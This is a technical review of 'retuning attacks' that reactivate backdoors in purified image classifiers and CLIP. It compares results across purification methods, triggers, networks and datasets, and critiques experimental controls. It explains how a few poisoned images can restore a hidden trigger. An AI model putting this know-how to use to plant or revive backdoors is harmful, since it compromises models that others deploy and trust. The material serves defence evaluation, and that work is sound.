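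The experiments are better evidence for the auditor's purpose than for this attack. Five images make up 0.5% of the retuning set. If a user fine-tuned on 50,000 images, the same five would make up 0.01%, and the model would train on many more clean images between appearances of the trigger. The user's images might also come from a different task, whereas the clean images in the retuning set come from the model's original training data. Min and colleagues consider it impractical for a real attacker to change a purified model's weights directly, so they developed an attack that only queries the model.

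Someone who has downloaded a suspicious model without knowing the trigger cannot make the poisoned images. They could use an estimated trigger instead, such as the one BTI-DBF produces. A sharp rise in ASR for the estimated trigger would be a warning, but a low ASR might only mean that the estimate was wrong.

### Why a clean model needs the same dose

The poisoned images in the retuning set could themselves introduce a new backdoor into the purified model, and retuning the clean model measures this effect. Min and colleagues' reasoning depends on the clean model's ASR staying low, which requires using few enough poisoned images. They report that ten BadNet images on CIFAR-10, twice the number they chose, would significantly raise the clean model's ASR and make the test unreliable, but they do not give the resulting ASR.

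A tester can find a suitable dose using only the clean model, by retuning it with one poisoned image, then two, then five and so on, and noting where its ASR begins to rise. The dose for the purified models should be below that point. Choosing the dose before retuning any purified model also prevents the tester from picking the one that produces the largest difference.

The right dose depends on the trigger and the network. The table gives ASR after retuning for the two control models, from Min and colleagues' experiments at a 5% poisoning rate. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet networks are ResNet-18.

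| Dataset and network | Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Clean | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Exactly purified | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Clean | 4.10% | 3.58% | 3.03% | 4.44% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Exactly purified | 1.48% | 3.51% | 6.28% | 1.71% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | Clean | 2.11% | 1.27% | 4.64% | 4.44% |
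| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | Exactly purified | 2.77% | 3.54% | 1.47% | 0.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.91% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Exactly purified | 0.10% | 0.07% | 1.32% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 0.76% | 0.60% | 2.72% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Exactly purified | 0.65% | 0.09% | 1.90% | – |

The clean ResNet-18 reaches its highest ASR on the Blended trigger, after training on a single poisoned image. One image is the minimum, so a tester who wanted a lower ASR in this control would have to reduce the learning rate or the number of epochs. Five BadNet images barely affect the clean ResNet-18 but bring the clean ResNet-50's ASR to 4.10%. On CIFAR-100, 25 BadNet images leave the clean model's ASR at 0.25%, probably because the learning rate is ten times lower.

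### Subtracting what the clean model learned

The simplest way to use the control is to subtract its ASR from that of the purified model. The ResNet-18 that Min and colleagues purified with ANP had an ASR of 0.30% on the Blended trigger before retuning and 54.93% afterwards. The clean model reached 8.12% with the same dose, which leaves

54.93% − 8.12% = 46.81 percentage points

that new learning of the kind seen in the clean model does not explain. On 9,000 triggered test images, the ANP model gives the target label to about 4,940 and the clean model to about 730. The difference is about 4,200 images.

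This result is less precise than its decimals suggest. Min and colleagues also report the clean ResNet-18 alongside their experiments at a 1% poisoning rate. A clean model has no poisoning rate, and its ASR before retuning is the same 0.90%, but its ASR on the Blended trigger after retuning is 2.77% there instead of 8.12%. They do not explain the difference, which could come from the choice of the one poisoned image, the random order of the batches or an unstated change in the settings. Subtracting 2.77% instead would give 52.16 points and leave the conclusion about ANP unchanged, but a purified model that reached only 10% would be impossible to judge on this trigger.

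Subtraction also assumes that the purified model and the clean model learn a new backdoor equally easily. They may not, because purification changes a model in ways unrelated to the trigger. FST, for example, replaces the final layer and rearranges the features within a few epochs. The resulting network could be less settled than one trained normally for 100 epochs, so a single poisoned image might influence it more.

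Retuning a clean model that has gone through the same purification would test whether the old backdoor causes the rise in ASR. If a clean model treated with FST kept a low ASR after retuning, the rise in the purified model would have to come from the backdoor. If its ASR also jumped, FST would have made the network easier to poison, and the retuning attack would be weak evidence of what remained of the backdoor. Min and colleagues compared their purified models only with an untreated clean model, so their results do not rule out the second explanation.

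Another check, which doesn't require a clean model, is to retune one copy of the purified model with the original trigger and another copy with a new trigger of the same kind, at the same dose. The new trigger could be a patch of the same size with a different pattern. If the original trigger reaches 90% and the new one stays near zero, the model must have kept something specific to the original. The comparison is fair only if the two triggers are equally easy to learn, so the tester should try several new ones. This check would be useful to an auditor who has found the attacker's poisoned images but has no trustworthy model of the same type.

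### Does exact purification remove the backdoor or immunise the model?

Exactly purified models also keep a low ASR after retuning, at most 6.28% in the table, but this does not yet show that their backdoors are gone.

Exact purification weakens the old link between the trigger and the target label, and it also directly trains the model to ignore the trigger. The retuning set contains between one and 35 images that contradict this training, and retuning lasts only five epochs. The clean model has never seen the trigger, so it has nothing to unlearn when the trigger first appears with the target label.

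Exact purification could therefore produce a low ASR by removing the backdoor, by immunising the model against learning the trigger again, or both. The existing figures may reflect some immunisation. A model that had only lost its backdoor should respond to retuning like a clean one, but in 13 of the 18 comparisons in the table, the exactly purified model has a lower ASR than the clean model after retuning. But most of these differences are below three percentage points, and without the spread between seeds they are weak evidence.

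At the doses in the table, the clean model's ASR is already so low that immunisation has little room to show. A better experiment would use a higher dose on purpose, such as the ten BadNet images that visibly affect a clean model, and would retune three models:

- a clean model
- a clean model after exact purification
- a backdoored model after exact purification.

Suppose the untreated clean model's ASR rose to 60% and the treated clean model's stayed at 5%. Training on correctly labelled triggered images would then have protected a model that had no backdoor, so a low ASR in the treated backdoored model would not show that its backdoor was gone. If both clean models rose to about 60%, immunisation would be negligible, and an ASR well above 60% in the treated backdoored model would point to a remaining backdoor.

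Min and colleagues did not include a clean model that had been put through exact purification. Until someone does, exact purification is best read as showing that the attack can fail on a model that once had a backdoor. This may be enough for a defender, since immunity to the trigger is useful whatever its cause. It is less informative about how much of the backdoor the other methods leave behind, because they never show the model the real trigger and so cannot immunise it in the same way.

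### An earlier experiment with larger doses

The idea of planting the same backdoor in a repaired model again predates the retuning attack. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, Sha, He and colleagues (2022) proposed super-fine-tuning, a purification method that fine-tunes the whole model on clean images while the learning rate repeatedly climbs to a high value and falls back. In their experiments, the high rates stopped the model from responding to the trigger, and the low rates preserved its accuracy. Since the method took only a few epochs, they wondered whether an attacker could restore the backdoor just as quickly.

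Sha and colleagues called this a re-injection attack. The attacker knows the original trigger, has access to the repaired model's weights and retrains the model on a poisoned dataset, using the same procedure and learning rate as the original attack. They varied the share of poisoned images from 0.1 down to 0.0001, or from 5,000 to five of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and tracked the attack success rate (ASR) over the first 25 epochs. They also ran the attack on a clean model and compared how many epochs it needed on each.

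Super-fine-tuning had reduced the ASR of a BadNets backdoor from 95.4% to 7.3%, and two epochs of re-injection with a share of 0.1 brought it back to 93.5%. A clean model needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With a share of 0.01, the clean model needed 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while the repaired models passed that figure within three to six epochs. Almost every purification method tested made the model easier to attack than a clean one.

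This design puts 5,000 poisoned images in the training data, so every model eventually learns the backdoor, including the clean one. A tester therefore has to compare how quickly the models learn it instead of their final ASR. Min and colleagues later reduced the number of poisoned images until the clean model hardly learned the trigger, which lets a tester compare ASR after a fixed number of epochs. A tester who measures speed can still rank the models when several end up near 100%. The two approaches can be combined by recording ASR after every epoch, or by finding the smallest number of poisoned images that brings each model to an ASR of 50%.

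One of the 2022 results shows why a tester should exclude models that purification has failed to repair. Sha and colleagues report that a method called ABL left the ASR of a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10 at 89.6%. They also report that three epochs of re-injection with a share of 0.001 gave an ASR of 76.3% after ABL and 2.3% after super-fine-tuning. If both ABL figures describe the same model, the backdoor was still present before re-injection. The 76.3% is then mostly due to the original backdoor, and the gap between the two methods is not good evidence that ABL resists re-injection less well.

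The clean model in this experiment, like the one in its successor, had not gone through any of the purification methods. The repaired models' faster learning could therefore come from remnants of the backdoor or from some other effect of the repair.

### What to record

The random seed matters most when the dose is small. With one Blended image in the retuning set, the result may depend on which photograph the tester chose. Min and colleagues report only averages over three seeds. An average of 55% could mean that all three runs ended near 55%, or that one stayed at zero and two rose above 80%. In the second case, some images would easily reactivate the backdoor and others would not. It is better to publish each run, and to use more than three seeds when the dose is only one or two images. Within each seed, all models should receive the same retuning set, so that the images cannot cause differences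 between them.

Beyond the seeds, a usable record of a retuning attack includes:

- the number of poisoned images, their share of the retuning set, and whether the model had seen them before
- the learning rate, number of epochs, batch size and optimiser
- ASR before retuning and after every epoch, for the purified model and for each control
- clean accuracy before and after, overall and for each class.

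Clean accuracy for each class may seem excessive, but an overall figure can hide serious damage. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, compared the accuracy of each class before and after purification. For a class *c*, they define the loss as

*D*_c = max(0, *A*_c(before) − *A*_c(after)),

where *A*_c is the share of ordinary test images of that class that the model classifies correctly. They then report the largest loss of any class and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of the classes.

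The need to check accuracy for each class is clearest on datasets with many classes. On CIFAR-100 with the BadNet trigger, ANP lowered overall clean accuracy by only 1.91 points, but one class lost 52 points. That class is one of a hundred, so its loss lowers overall accuracy by just 0.52 points. Gains in other classes can hide a class's loss completely. In another CIFAR-100 experiment from the same study, the D3 method reduced ASR to 0.05% and improved overall accuracy by 0.72 points, while the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions.

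In the ANP example, the class that lost 52 points was the target class, which was among the worst-affected classes in all three repetitions. A model that no longer recognises many real members of the target class gives the target label less often in general, and probably gives it less often to triggered images too. Part of the low ASR before retuning may therefore come from this general shift away from the target label and not from a repair of the backdoor. Retuning can reverse the shift because the retuning set contains correctly labelled clean images of the target class.

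In one of Min and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 with the LC trigger at a 10% poisoning rate seems to have lost the ability to recognise ordinary target-class images. After ANP, its clean accuracy was 84.72% and its ASR was 0.00%. Five epochs of retuning raised these to 92.00% and 91.41%. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the test images, so with a gain of more than seven points in clean accuracy, the model had probably relearned the target class along with the trigger. Accuracy by class would confirm this. The tester can also count how many ordinary images from other classes the model assigns to the target label before and after retuning. If that number rises together with ASR, the model is assigning the target label more often even without the trigger, so the trigger explains only part of the change.

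Watching only the target class is not enough. Song and colleagues examined 48 combinations of dataset, attack and purification method, and in 36 of them the target class was never the worst affected. The damaged classes also differed between purification methods, so a tester cannot list the vulnerable classes in advance.

Their procedure for choosing which purified models to examine is also useful for retuning. They started every method from the same backdoored model, gave all methods the same clean images within each repetition, and accepted only models with an ASR of at most 10%. From those, they chose the one with the highest overall clean accuracy, and only then looked at individual classes. When none of the three repetitions met the ASR limit, they marked the case as not qualified instead of dropping it.

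Accuracy losses in single classes need some caution on CIFAR-100, because each class has only 100 test images. A three-point loss is three images, and a few of the hundred classes will lose more than that after almost any fine-tuning. The retuned clean model is again the baseline, because its per-class accuracies also shift a little during five epochs of training on 1,000 images.

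## Reading the results across datasets, networks and backdoor types

The retuning attack restored the backdoor in most of the purified models that Min and colleagues tested. Their results cover 111 cases, each a combination of purification method, trigger, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The attack success rate (ASR) after retuning was above 50% in 96 cases and at least 90% in 54. The ASR never exceeded 8.12% for the clean model or 6.28% for the exactly purified model.

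The other 15 cases matter to anyone who has one particular model to judge, because they show that the outcome depends on the setting.

### Backdoor types on CIFAR-10

The table gives ASR after retuning for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.20% | 8.12% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Exactly purified | 1.08% | 4.93% | 2.47% | 0.41% |
| ANP | 100% | 54.93% | 82.74% | 97.92% |
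| I-BAU | 100% | 100% | 93.99% | 99.29% |
| FT-SAM | 100% | 78.93% | 72.20% | 97.91% |
| FST | 100% | 99.87% | 85.53% | 90.36% |
| BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.80% | 68.57% | 99.97% |
| Mean of the five methods | 100% | 86.7% | 80.6% | 97.1% |

BadNet returned completely under all five methods, although its ASR before retuning was only 0.78% to 4.24%. LC returned almost completely. Blended and SSBA returned less fully, and their results varied more between methods.

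This order does not measure how persistent each backdoor is, because the dose of poisoned images differed between triggers. SSBA returned least despite having the largest dose. Subtracting the clean model's ASR also reverses the order of Blended and SSBA, leaving 78.6 points for Blended and 79.3 for SSBA. For BadNet, all five methods are at 100%, so the test cannot distinguish which of them removed more of the backdoor. Ranking them would require a smaller dose or fewer epochs.

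A low ASR before retuning did not predict a low ASR afterward. FST had reduced the ASR of all four backdoors to below 1%, but retuning raised each to at least 85%. Averaged over the four triggers, ASR after retuning ranged from 83.9% for ANP to 98.3% for I-BAU.

A user could not have detected the backdoor's return from clean accuracy either. None of the 20 purified models in the table lost more than 1.41 points of clean accuracy during retuning, and all four I-BAU models gained some. With the LC trigger, for example, retuning raised the I-BAU model's clean accuracy from 92.80% to 94.38% while the backdoor's success rate returned to 99.29%.

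Combining two of the methods did not help. Min and colleagues also fine-tuned models on BTI-DBF's generated images with sharpness-aware minimization, the technique behind FT-SAM. After retuning, ASR was 100% for BadNet, 94.12% for SSBA and 92.01% for LC. Blended also reached 100%, but its ASR was 42.49% before retuning, so purification had already failed.

### Poisoning rates

The next table gives ASR after retuning for the same network at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. A dash marks a case the study left out because purification had not worked.

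| Model | BadNet, 1% | BadNet, 10% | Blended, 1% | Blended, 10% | SSBA, 1% | SSBA, 10% | LC, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.50% | 0.20% | 2.77% | 8.12% | 0.98% | 1.26% | 1.33% |
| Exactly purified | 0.68% | 1.58% | 0.51% | 4.78% | 0.80% | 3.70% | 2.03% |
| ANP | 87.11% | 100% | 0.82% | 76.96% | 48.21% | 91.92% | 91.41% |
| I-BAU | 95.67% | 100% | 99.91% | 99.99% | 58.04% | 97.32% | 99.49% |
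| FT-SAM | 41.72% | 100% | – | 32.16% | 55.51% | 81.59% | 98.91% |
| FST | 90.07% | 100% | 99.90% | 99.96% | 80.23% | 93.91% | 73.68% |
| BTI-DBF | 99.98% | 100% | 95.21% | 83.43% | 36.84% | 93.82% | 91.93% |

Backdoors planted with more images generally returned more strongly. At poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, the mean ASR after retuning was 83%, 100% and 100% for BadNet, 56%, 81% and 92% for SSBA, and 74%, 89% and 90% for Blended. The Blended means leave out FT-SAM so that all three cover the same methods. The study lists only one dose for each trigger on CIFAR-10, so the weaker return at 1% is probably not due to a smaller dose.

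Part of the difference for SSBA comes from the original attack, which worked on only 79.98% of triggered images at a 1% poisoning rate. A return to 80.23%, as after FST, is therefore a full recovery. Dividing ASR after retuning by the backdoored model's ASR adjusts for this. For SSBA, the ratio is 70% at a 1% poisoning rate, 84% at 5% and 93% at 10%, so it still rises with the poisoning rate.

Individual methods do not always follow the trend. With the Blended trigger, FT-SAM fell from 78.93% at a 5% rate to 32.16% at 10%, and the mean for LC fell from 97% to 91%.

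### Networks

On CIFAR-10, the study used the same doses and learning rate for all three networks, so comparing networks involves fewer confounding differences than comparing datasets. The table gives ASR after retuning at a 5% poisoning rate.

| Network | Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 4.10% | 3.58% | 3.03% | 4.44% |
| ResNet-50 | Exactly purified | 1.48% | 3.51% | 6.28% | 1.71% |
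| ResNet-50 | ANP | 92.02% | 76.51% | 85.51% | 81.14% |
| ResNet-50 | I-BAU | 17.94% | 98.49% | 92.94% | 23.73% |
| ResNet-50 | FT-SAM | 66.87% | 69.04% | 75.49% | 17.96% |
| ResNet-50 | FST | 85.08% | 99.37% | 81.04% | 56.07% |
| ResNet-50 | BTI-DBF | 100% | 99.70% | 68.63% | 89.93% |
| DenseNet-161 | Clean | 2.11% | 1.27% | 4.64% | 4.44% |
| DenseNet-161 | Exactly purified | 2.77% | 3.54% | 1.47% | 0.95% |
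| DenseNet-161 | ANP | – | 93.72% | 47.47% | 71.10% |
| DenseNet-161 | I-BAU | 91.40% | 90.40% | 78.77% | 82.47% |
| DenseNet-161 | FT-SAM | 100% | 78.21% | 35.97% | 12.23% |
| DenseNet-161 | FST | 99.86% | 83.06% | 68.82% | 72.61% |
| DenseNet-161 | BTI-DBF | 97.73% | 26.20% | 48.47% | 100% |

The order of the backdoor types changes with the network. LC returned to a mean of 97% on ResNet-18, but only to 54% on ResNet-50 and 68% on DenseNet-161. BadNet returned completely on ResNet-18, but on ResNet-50 its mean was 72%, behind Blended (89%) and SSBA (81%). The clean ResNet-50 picked up more of the BadNet trigger than the clean ResNet-18 did, so slow learning of the trigger does not explain BadNet's lower result on ResNet-50.

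Testing on a single network can be misleading. With the LC trigger, FT-SAM ended at 97.91% on ResNet-18, but at 12.23% on DenseNet-161 and 17.96% on ResNet-50, where it would look fairly robust.

### Datasets

CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have retuning results for only three of the five methods, so the CIFAR-10 mean in the table covers only those three. All models are ResNet-18s trained at a 5% poisoning rate.

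| Dataset | Model | BadNet | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mean of the three methods | 100% | 92.9% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 0.25% | 0.39% | 1.91% |
| CIFAR-100 | Exactly purified | 0.10% | 0.07% | 1.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | FT-SAM | 95.30% | 97.90% | 78.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | FST | 93.71% | 100% | 59.90% |
| CIFAR-100 | BTI-DBF | 59.29% | 70.44% | 46.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mean of the three methods | 82.8% | 89.4% | 61.4% |
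| Tiny-ImageNet | Clean | 0.76% | 0.60% | 2.72% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Exactly purified | 0.65% | 0.09% | 1.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FT-SAM | 84.64% | 99.41% | 77.85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | FST | 93.49% | 60.12% | 77.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | BTI-DBF | 68.29% | 38.13% | 77.25% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Mean of the three methods | 82.1% | 65.9% | 77.6% |

Over all three triggers, the mean is 89% on CIFAR-10, 78% on CIFAR-100 and 75% on Tiny-ImageNet. The dose, the learning rate, the way the network had learned the backdoor and the purification settings all differed between the datasets. FST, for instance, uses a term that turns the final layer away from the old one. The weight on this term was 0.1 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.001 on the other datasets, to protect clean accuracy. The lower means therefore don't show that backdoors are easier to remove from models with more classes.

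Averaging also hides large differences between methods. Blended results on Tiny-ImageNet range from 38.13% after BTI-DBF to 99.41% after FT-SAM, while the three SSBA results lie within one point of each other. Results on all the datasets are still far above the controls. Even the lowest in the table, 38.13%, is more than 60 times the clean model's 0.60%.

### Backdoors that barely returned

Six of the 111 cases ended below 30%. For each, the table also lists the highest ASR that another purification method reached after retuning with the same trigger, network and poisoning rate.

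| Case | ASR before | ASR after | Clean model after | Highest other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP, Blended, ResNet-18, 1% | 0.29% | 0.82% | 2.77% | 99.91% |
| FT-SAM, LC, DenseNet-161, 5% | 2.52% | 12.23% | 4.44% | 100% |
| I-BAU, BadNet, ResNet-50, 5% | 1.23% | 17.94% | 4.10% | 100% |
| FT-SAM, LC, ResNet-50, 5% | 3.73% | 17.96% | 4.44% | 89.93% |
| I-BAU, LC, ResNet-50, 5% | 3.91% | 23.73% | 4.44% | 89.93% |
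| BTI-DBF, Blended, DenseNet-161, 5% | 1.80% | 26.20% | 1.27% | 93.72% |

The last column shows that the same dose brought the backdoor back almost completely in a model purified by another method. The dose was therefore not too small for these triggers and networks, so something about the purification must have made the difference.

The ANP result is the only one of the 111 in which the purified model ended below the clean model. Its average of 0.82% over three runs means that no run exceeded 2.46%, so it is unlikely to combine successes and failures. By this test, the purified model was as resistant as one that had never had a backdoor. ANP did not achieve this elsewhere. With the Blended trigger on the same network, its models ended at 54.93% at a 5% poisoning rate and 76.96% at 10%.

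The other five are harder to interpret because their averages could come from runs that ended far apart. All five ended 8 to 25 points above their clean models, so the backdoor had started to return. Retuning for more epochs would show whether it stays at that level or just comes back more slowly.

Min and colleagues conclude that models purified by any of the methods quickly regain a high ASR across datasets, networks and poisoning rates. They do not discuss the exceptions. Their conclusion is right about the methods, since each of the five produced models whose ASR returned to 100%, and a defender can't know in advance in which settings the ASR will stay low. But it is too strong for every purified model. Only the models purified with FST had an ASR above 50% in every case after retuning, the lowest being 56.07%. The ASR was below 50% in five cases each for FT-SAM and BTI-DBF, three for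 ANP and two for I-BAU.

### Ten backdoor types in a later study

Zhu and colleagues, whose 2026 study also proposed the standard of complete backdoor unlearning, applied the retuning attack to more kinds of backdoor. They included BadNets, Blended and SSBA, and added seven others:

- WaNet bends the image slightly, so the trigger is a distortion instead of an added pattern.
- Refool adds a faint reflection, like one in a window pane.
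- IAD uses a second network to generate a different trigger for each image.
- SIG lays a wave-like pattern of stripes over images of the target class and leaves their labels correct.
- Narcissus also leaves the labels correct. Its trigger is a noise pattern that the attacker optimises to resemble the target class, and 25 poisoned images are enough on CIFAR-10.
- Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch use a weaker trigger in training than at test time and leave some triggered images with their true labels. This makes the features of poisoned and ordinary images harder to tell apart.

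The study retuned models purified by ANP and BTI-DBF, and by two methods that the 2024 experiments did not include, RNP and SAU. RNP is another pruning method. SAU, like I-BAU, generates misleading images and trains the model to classify them correctly. The table gives ASR (%) before and after retuning for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The poisoning rate was 10% except for SIG (2.5%) and Narcissus (0.05%).

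| Trigger | Dose | Exactly purified | ANP | BTI-DBF | RNP | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 5 | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.6 → 3.6 | 5.4 → 88.6 | 0.7 → 1.7 | 3.0 → 96.9 |
| Blended | 1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 4.3 → 27.5 | 82.6 → 96.5 | 3.8 → 21.6 | 8.0 → 45.2 |
| SSBA | 5 | 0.0 → 26.1 | 0.7 → 44.9 | 1.8 → 2.3 | 0.4 → 92.5 | 2.7 → 73.5 |
| WaNet | 5 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.6 → 6.9 | 8.0 → 97.7 | 3.1 → 20.7 | 1.8 → 96.1 |
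| Refool | 2 | 2.6 → 70.8 | 0.7 → 75.0 | 20.6 → 88.7 | 4.0 → 27.0 | 3.1 → 88.5 |
| IAD | 5 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 4.2 → 51.6 | 3.8 → 29.1 | 3.0 → 45.8 | 6.8 → 68.5 |
| SIG | 2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 12.0 → 71.2 | 83.3 → 92.9 | 71.9 → 76.5 | 35.2 → 88.1 |
| Narcissus | 2 | 0.5 → 2.6 | 97.5 → 99.3 | 1.4 → 95.4 | 99.5 → 99.8 | 10.3 → 93.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.3 → 62.6 | 30.4 → 61.2 | 12.3 → 54.5 | 5.5 → 72.9 |
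| Adap-Patch | 2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 32.9 → 70.9 | 16.8 → 31.0 | 73.5 → 89.8 | 31.9 → 53.9 |
| Mean after | | 10.0 | 51.4 | 68.3 | 53.0 | 77.7 |

Many of the high figures are weak evidence about retuning because purification had not removed the backdoor. In 16 of the 40 cases, ASR was above 10% before retuning. Fourteen of these cases involve SIG, Narcissus or the two adaptive attacks, against which purification often fails. Zhu and colleagues explain that such attacks entangle the backdoor with the features the model uses for ordinary classification, so purification cannot easily remove one without damaging the other.

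The remaining 24 cases include clear reactivations of new backdoor types. WaNet rose from 1.8% to 96.1% after purification with SAU, and Narcissus from 1.4% to 95.4% after purification with BTI-DBF. In both cases the exactly purified model stayed below 3%, much as in the 2024 results.

With Refool, by contrast, the exactly purified model rose from 2.6% to 70.8%, higher than the model purified by RNP. Either fine-tuning on the real trigger left much of this backdoor in place, or two poisoned images were enough to teach it to the model again. Testing the attack on a clean model would distinguish these explanations. Zhu and colleagues write that clean models resist the attack, but their results tables do not include one. The Refool figures for the other methods are therefore poor evidence that a backdoor survived. The same is true to a lesser degree of the SSBA figures, because the exactly purified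 model reached 26.1% there.

### Where the two studies disagree

Zhu and colleagues repeated the attack with ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet and with VGG19, an older 19-layer network, on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. The next table gives the number of cases in both studies with an ASR of at most 10% before retuning.

| Study and setting | Cases with ASR of at most 10% before | Below 50% after | Below 20% after |
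|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, all settings | 109 | 15 | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Zhu and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Zhu and colleagues, GTSRB | 25 | 11 | 8 |

Retuning left ASR below 50% in 14% of cases in the earlier study and 45% in the later one, so backdoors came back less often in the later study. Both studies support the finding that a low ASR before retuning does not show that a backdoor is gone.

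The two studies differ most on BadNet. Both used five poisoned images to retune a ResNet-18 that had learned the BadNet trigger at a 10% poisoning rate and had then been purified with ANP. Retuning raised the ASR from 0.60% to 100% in the 2024 study and to 3.60% in the 2026 study.

One possible reason is that ANP pruned more heavily in the 2026 study, which would leave less of the backdoor to recover. ANP lowered clean accuracy by 3.75 points in that study, from 90.00% to 86.25%, compared with 0.44 points in 2024. The Blended results also fit this explanation. In 2026, ANP lowered clean accuracy by 5.94 points and ASR after retuning was 27.50%, compared with 0.08 points and 76.96% in 2024. But heavier pruning cannot be the whole explanation, because RNP kept BadNets ASR at 1.66% without lowering clean accuracy.

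The number of poisoned images used for retuning probably explains much of the disagreement about SSBA. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 2024 study used 35 and restored SSBA's attack success rate to about 77% after each of three purification methods. The 2026 study used five, and the rate stayed below 5% after all four methods it tested. Those four results may show only that five images are too few. SSBA accounts for ten of the 33 cases below 50% in the 2026 study, but 38% of the remaining cases are also below 50%.

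The size of the retuning set is also uncertain. Zhu and colleagues state that they added clean images amounting to 0.02% of the training set, which would be ten images on CIFAR-10. This may be a slip, because they also say that they followed the original recipe, in which the retuning set is 2% of the training set. If 0.02% is correct, their attack was very different from the original. A third of the BadNets retuning set would be poisoned, but with so few images each epoch might update the weights only once.

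Some of the original backdoors on GTSRB were weak. SSBA had an ASR of 51.93% before purification, so its return to 30.48% after RNP is more than half of its original ASR. A fixed threshold of 50% makes such cases look more robust than they are.

Some of the exceptions are consistent enough to be interesting. IAD stayed fairly low after BTI-DBF in all three settings (29.10%, 1.90% and 16.54%), whereas after ANP and SAU the same dose brought it to between 52% and 96%. BTI-DBF trains a generator to produce its estimated triggers, and IAD's triggers also come from a generator, so the estimate may be unusually good for this backdoor. RNP, on the other hand, seemed robust on Tiny-ImageNet, where six of its seven eligible cases ended below 20%. On GTSRB, six of its seven ended above 60%. (Its GTSRB results for BadNets and Adap-Patch are identical in every figure, so one of them is probably a copying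 error.)

### Vision transformers

All the purified models discussed so far are convolutional networks. Vision transformers instead divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Zhu and colleagues retuned vision transformers, but only ones they had purified with their own method, BI-BAU, so there are no comparable results for ANP, FST or the other standard methods.

The only existing method they retuned on a transformer was CleanCLIP, a defence for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They planted a backdoor in CLIP, purified it with CleanCLIP and measured ASR on ImageNet classification. Retuning raised the ASR of the BadNets backdoor to 42.70%. BadCLIP, a stronger attack made for such models, still had an ASR of 92.12% before any retuning, so its backdoor was still active and could not be used to test reactivation. One method and one usable backdoor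 are too little to tell whether backdoors return more or less easily in transformers than in convolutional networks.

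## Testing whether clean images alone bring a backdoor back

In Min and colleagues' main experiments, every retuning set contains at least one poisoned image, which a user with trustworthy data would never supply. If clean images alone could restore a backdoor, users would restore it themselves whenever they fine-tuned the purified model for a new task, and the attacker would not need to do anything more.

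The ANP model whose ASR stayed below 1% after retuning with the Blended trigger had trained on 999 clean images, which evidently did not revive its backdoor. Where ASR rose to 90% or more, the clean images might have contributed, but only a run without poisoned images could show how much, and Min and colleagues' main results do not include one. The available evidence comes from related experiments on partly repaired models, on classifiers trained to forget particular photographs, and on backdoors that attackers designed to stay inactive until someone fine-tunes the model.

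### Clean fine-tuning after pruning

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, measured ASR before and after clean fine-tuning of a pruned model. They used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate. The defender had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set and proceeded as follows:

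1. Train a copy of the backdoored model to misclassify the clean images, until its accuracy falls to about 10%, the level of guessing.
2. For each neuron, add up the absolute changes in its weights. The neurons that change most here also tend to change most when a model unlearns poisoned images, so the defender can find them without knowing the trigger.
3. Go back to the original backdoored model, select the 15% of neurons with the largest totals, and set to zero the 70% of their weights that changed most.
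4. Fine-tune the model on the clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

The table gives ASR at each stage, with clean accuracy in brackets. LF is a trigger made of a smooth, low-frequency pattern.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | After zeroing weights | After ordinary clean fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with a gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% (91.32%) | 0.00% (80.94%) | 1.69% (90.66%) | 1.37% (90.72%) |
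| Blended | 99.92% (93.47%) | 0.00% (82.72%) | 6.39% (91.40%) | 2.61% (91.61%) |
| LF | 99.28% (93.19%) | 0.00% (82.42%) | 5.57% (91.51%) | 2.64% (91.20%) |
| SSBA | 97.86% (92.88%) | 0.00% (83.10%) | 7.60% (91.12%) | 1.66% (91.57%) |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised ASR slightly for all four triggers. The BadNets result is little evidence that the backdoor returned, since even a clean model gives the target label to around 1% of triggered images. ASR for the other three rose to between 5% and 8%, which is probably more than ordinary errors would produce, although there was no clean model treated the same way for comparison. The largest rise, for SSBA, recovered less than a tenth of the original ASR.

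The backdoors in the starting models may also have been unusually easy to reactivate. The models' accuracies and ASRs are identical to those from another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which they zeroed more and more neurons until ASR was almost zero. If these are the same models, zeroing had only just disabled the backdoor. The models had also lost about ten points of clean accuracy, so fine-tuning had a lot to repair and would have changed the weights more than in a finished model.

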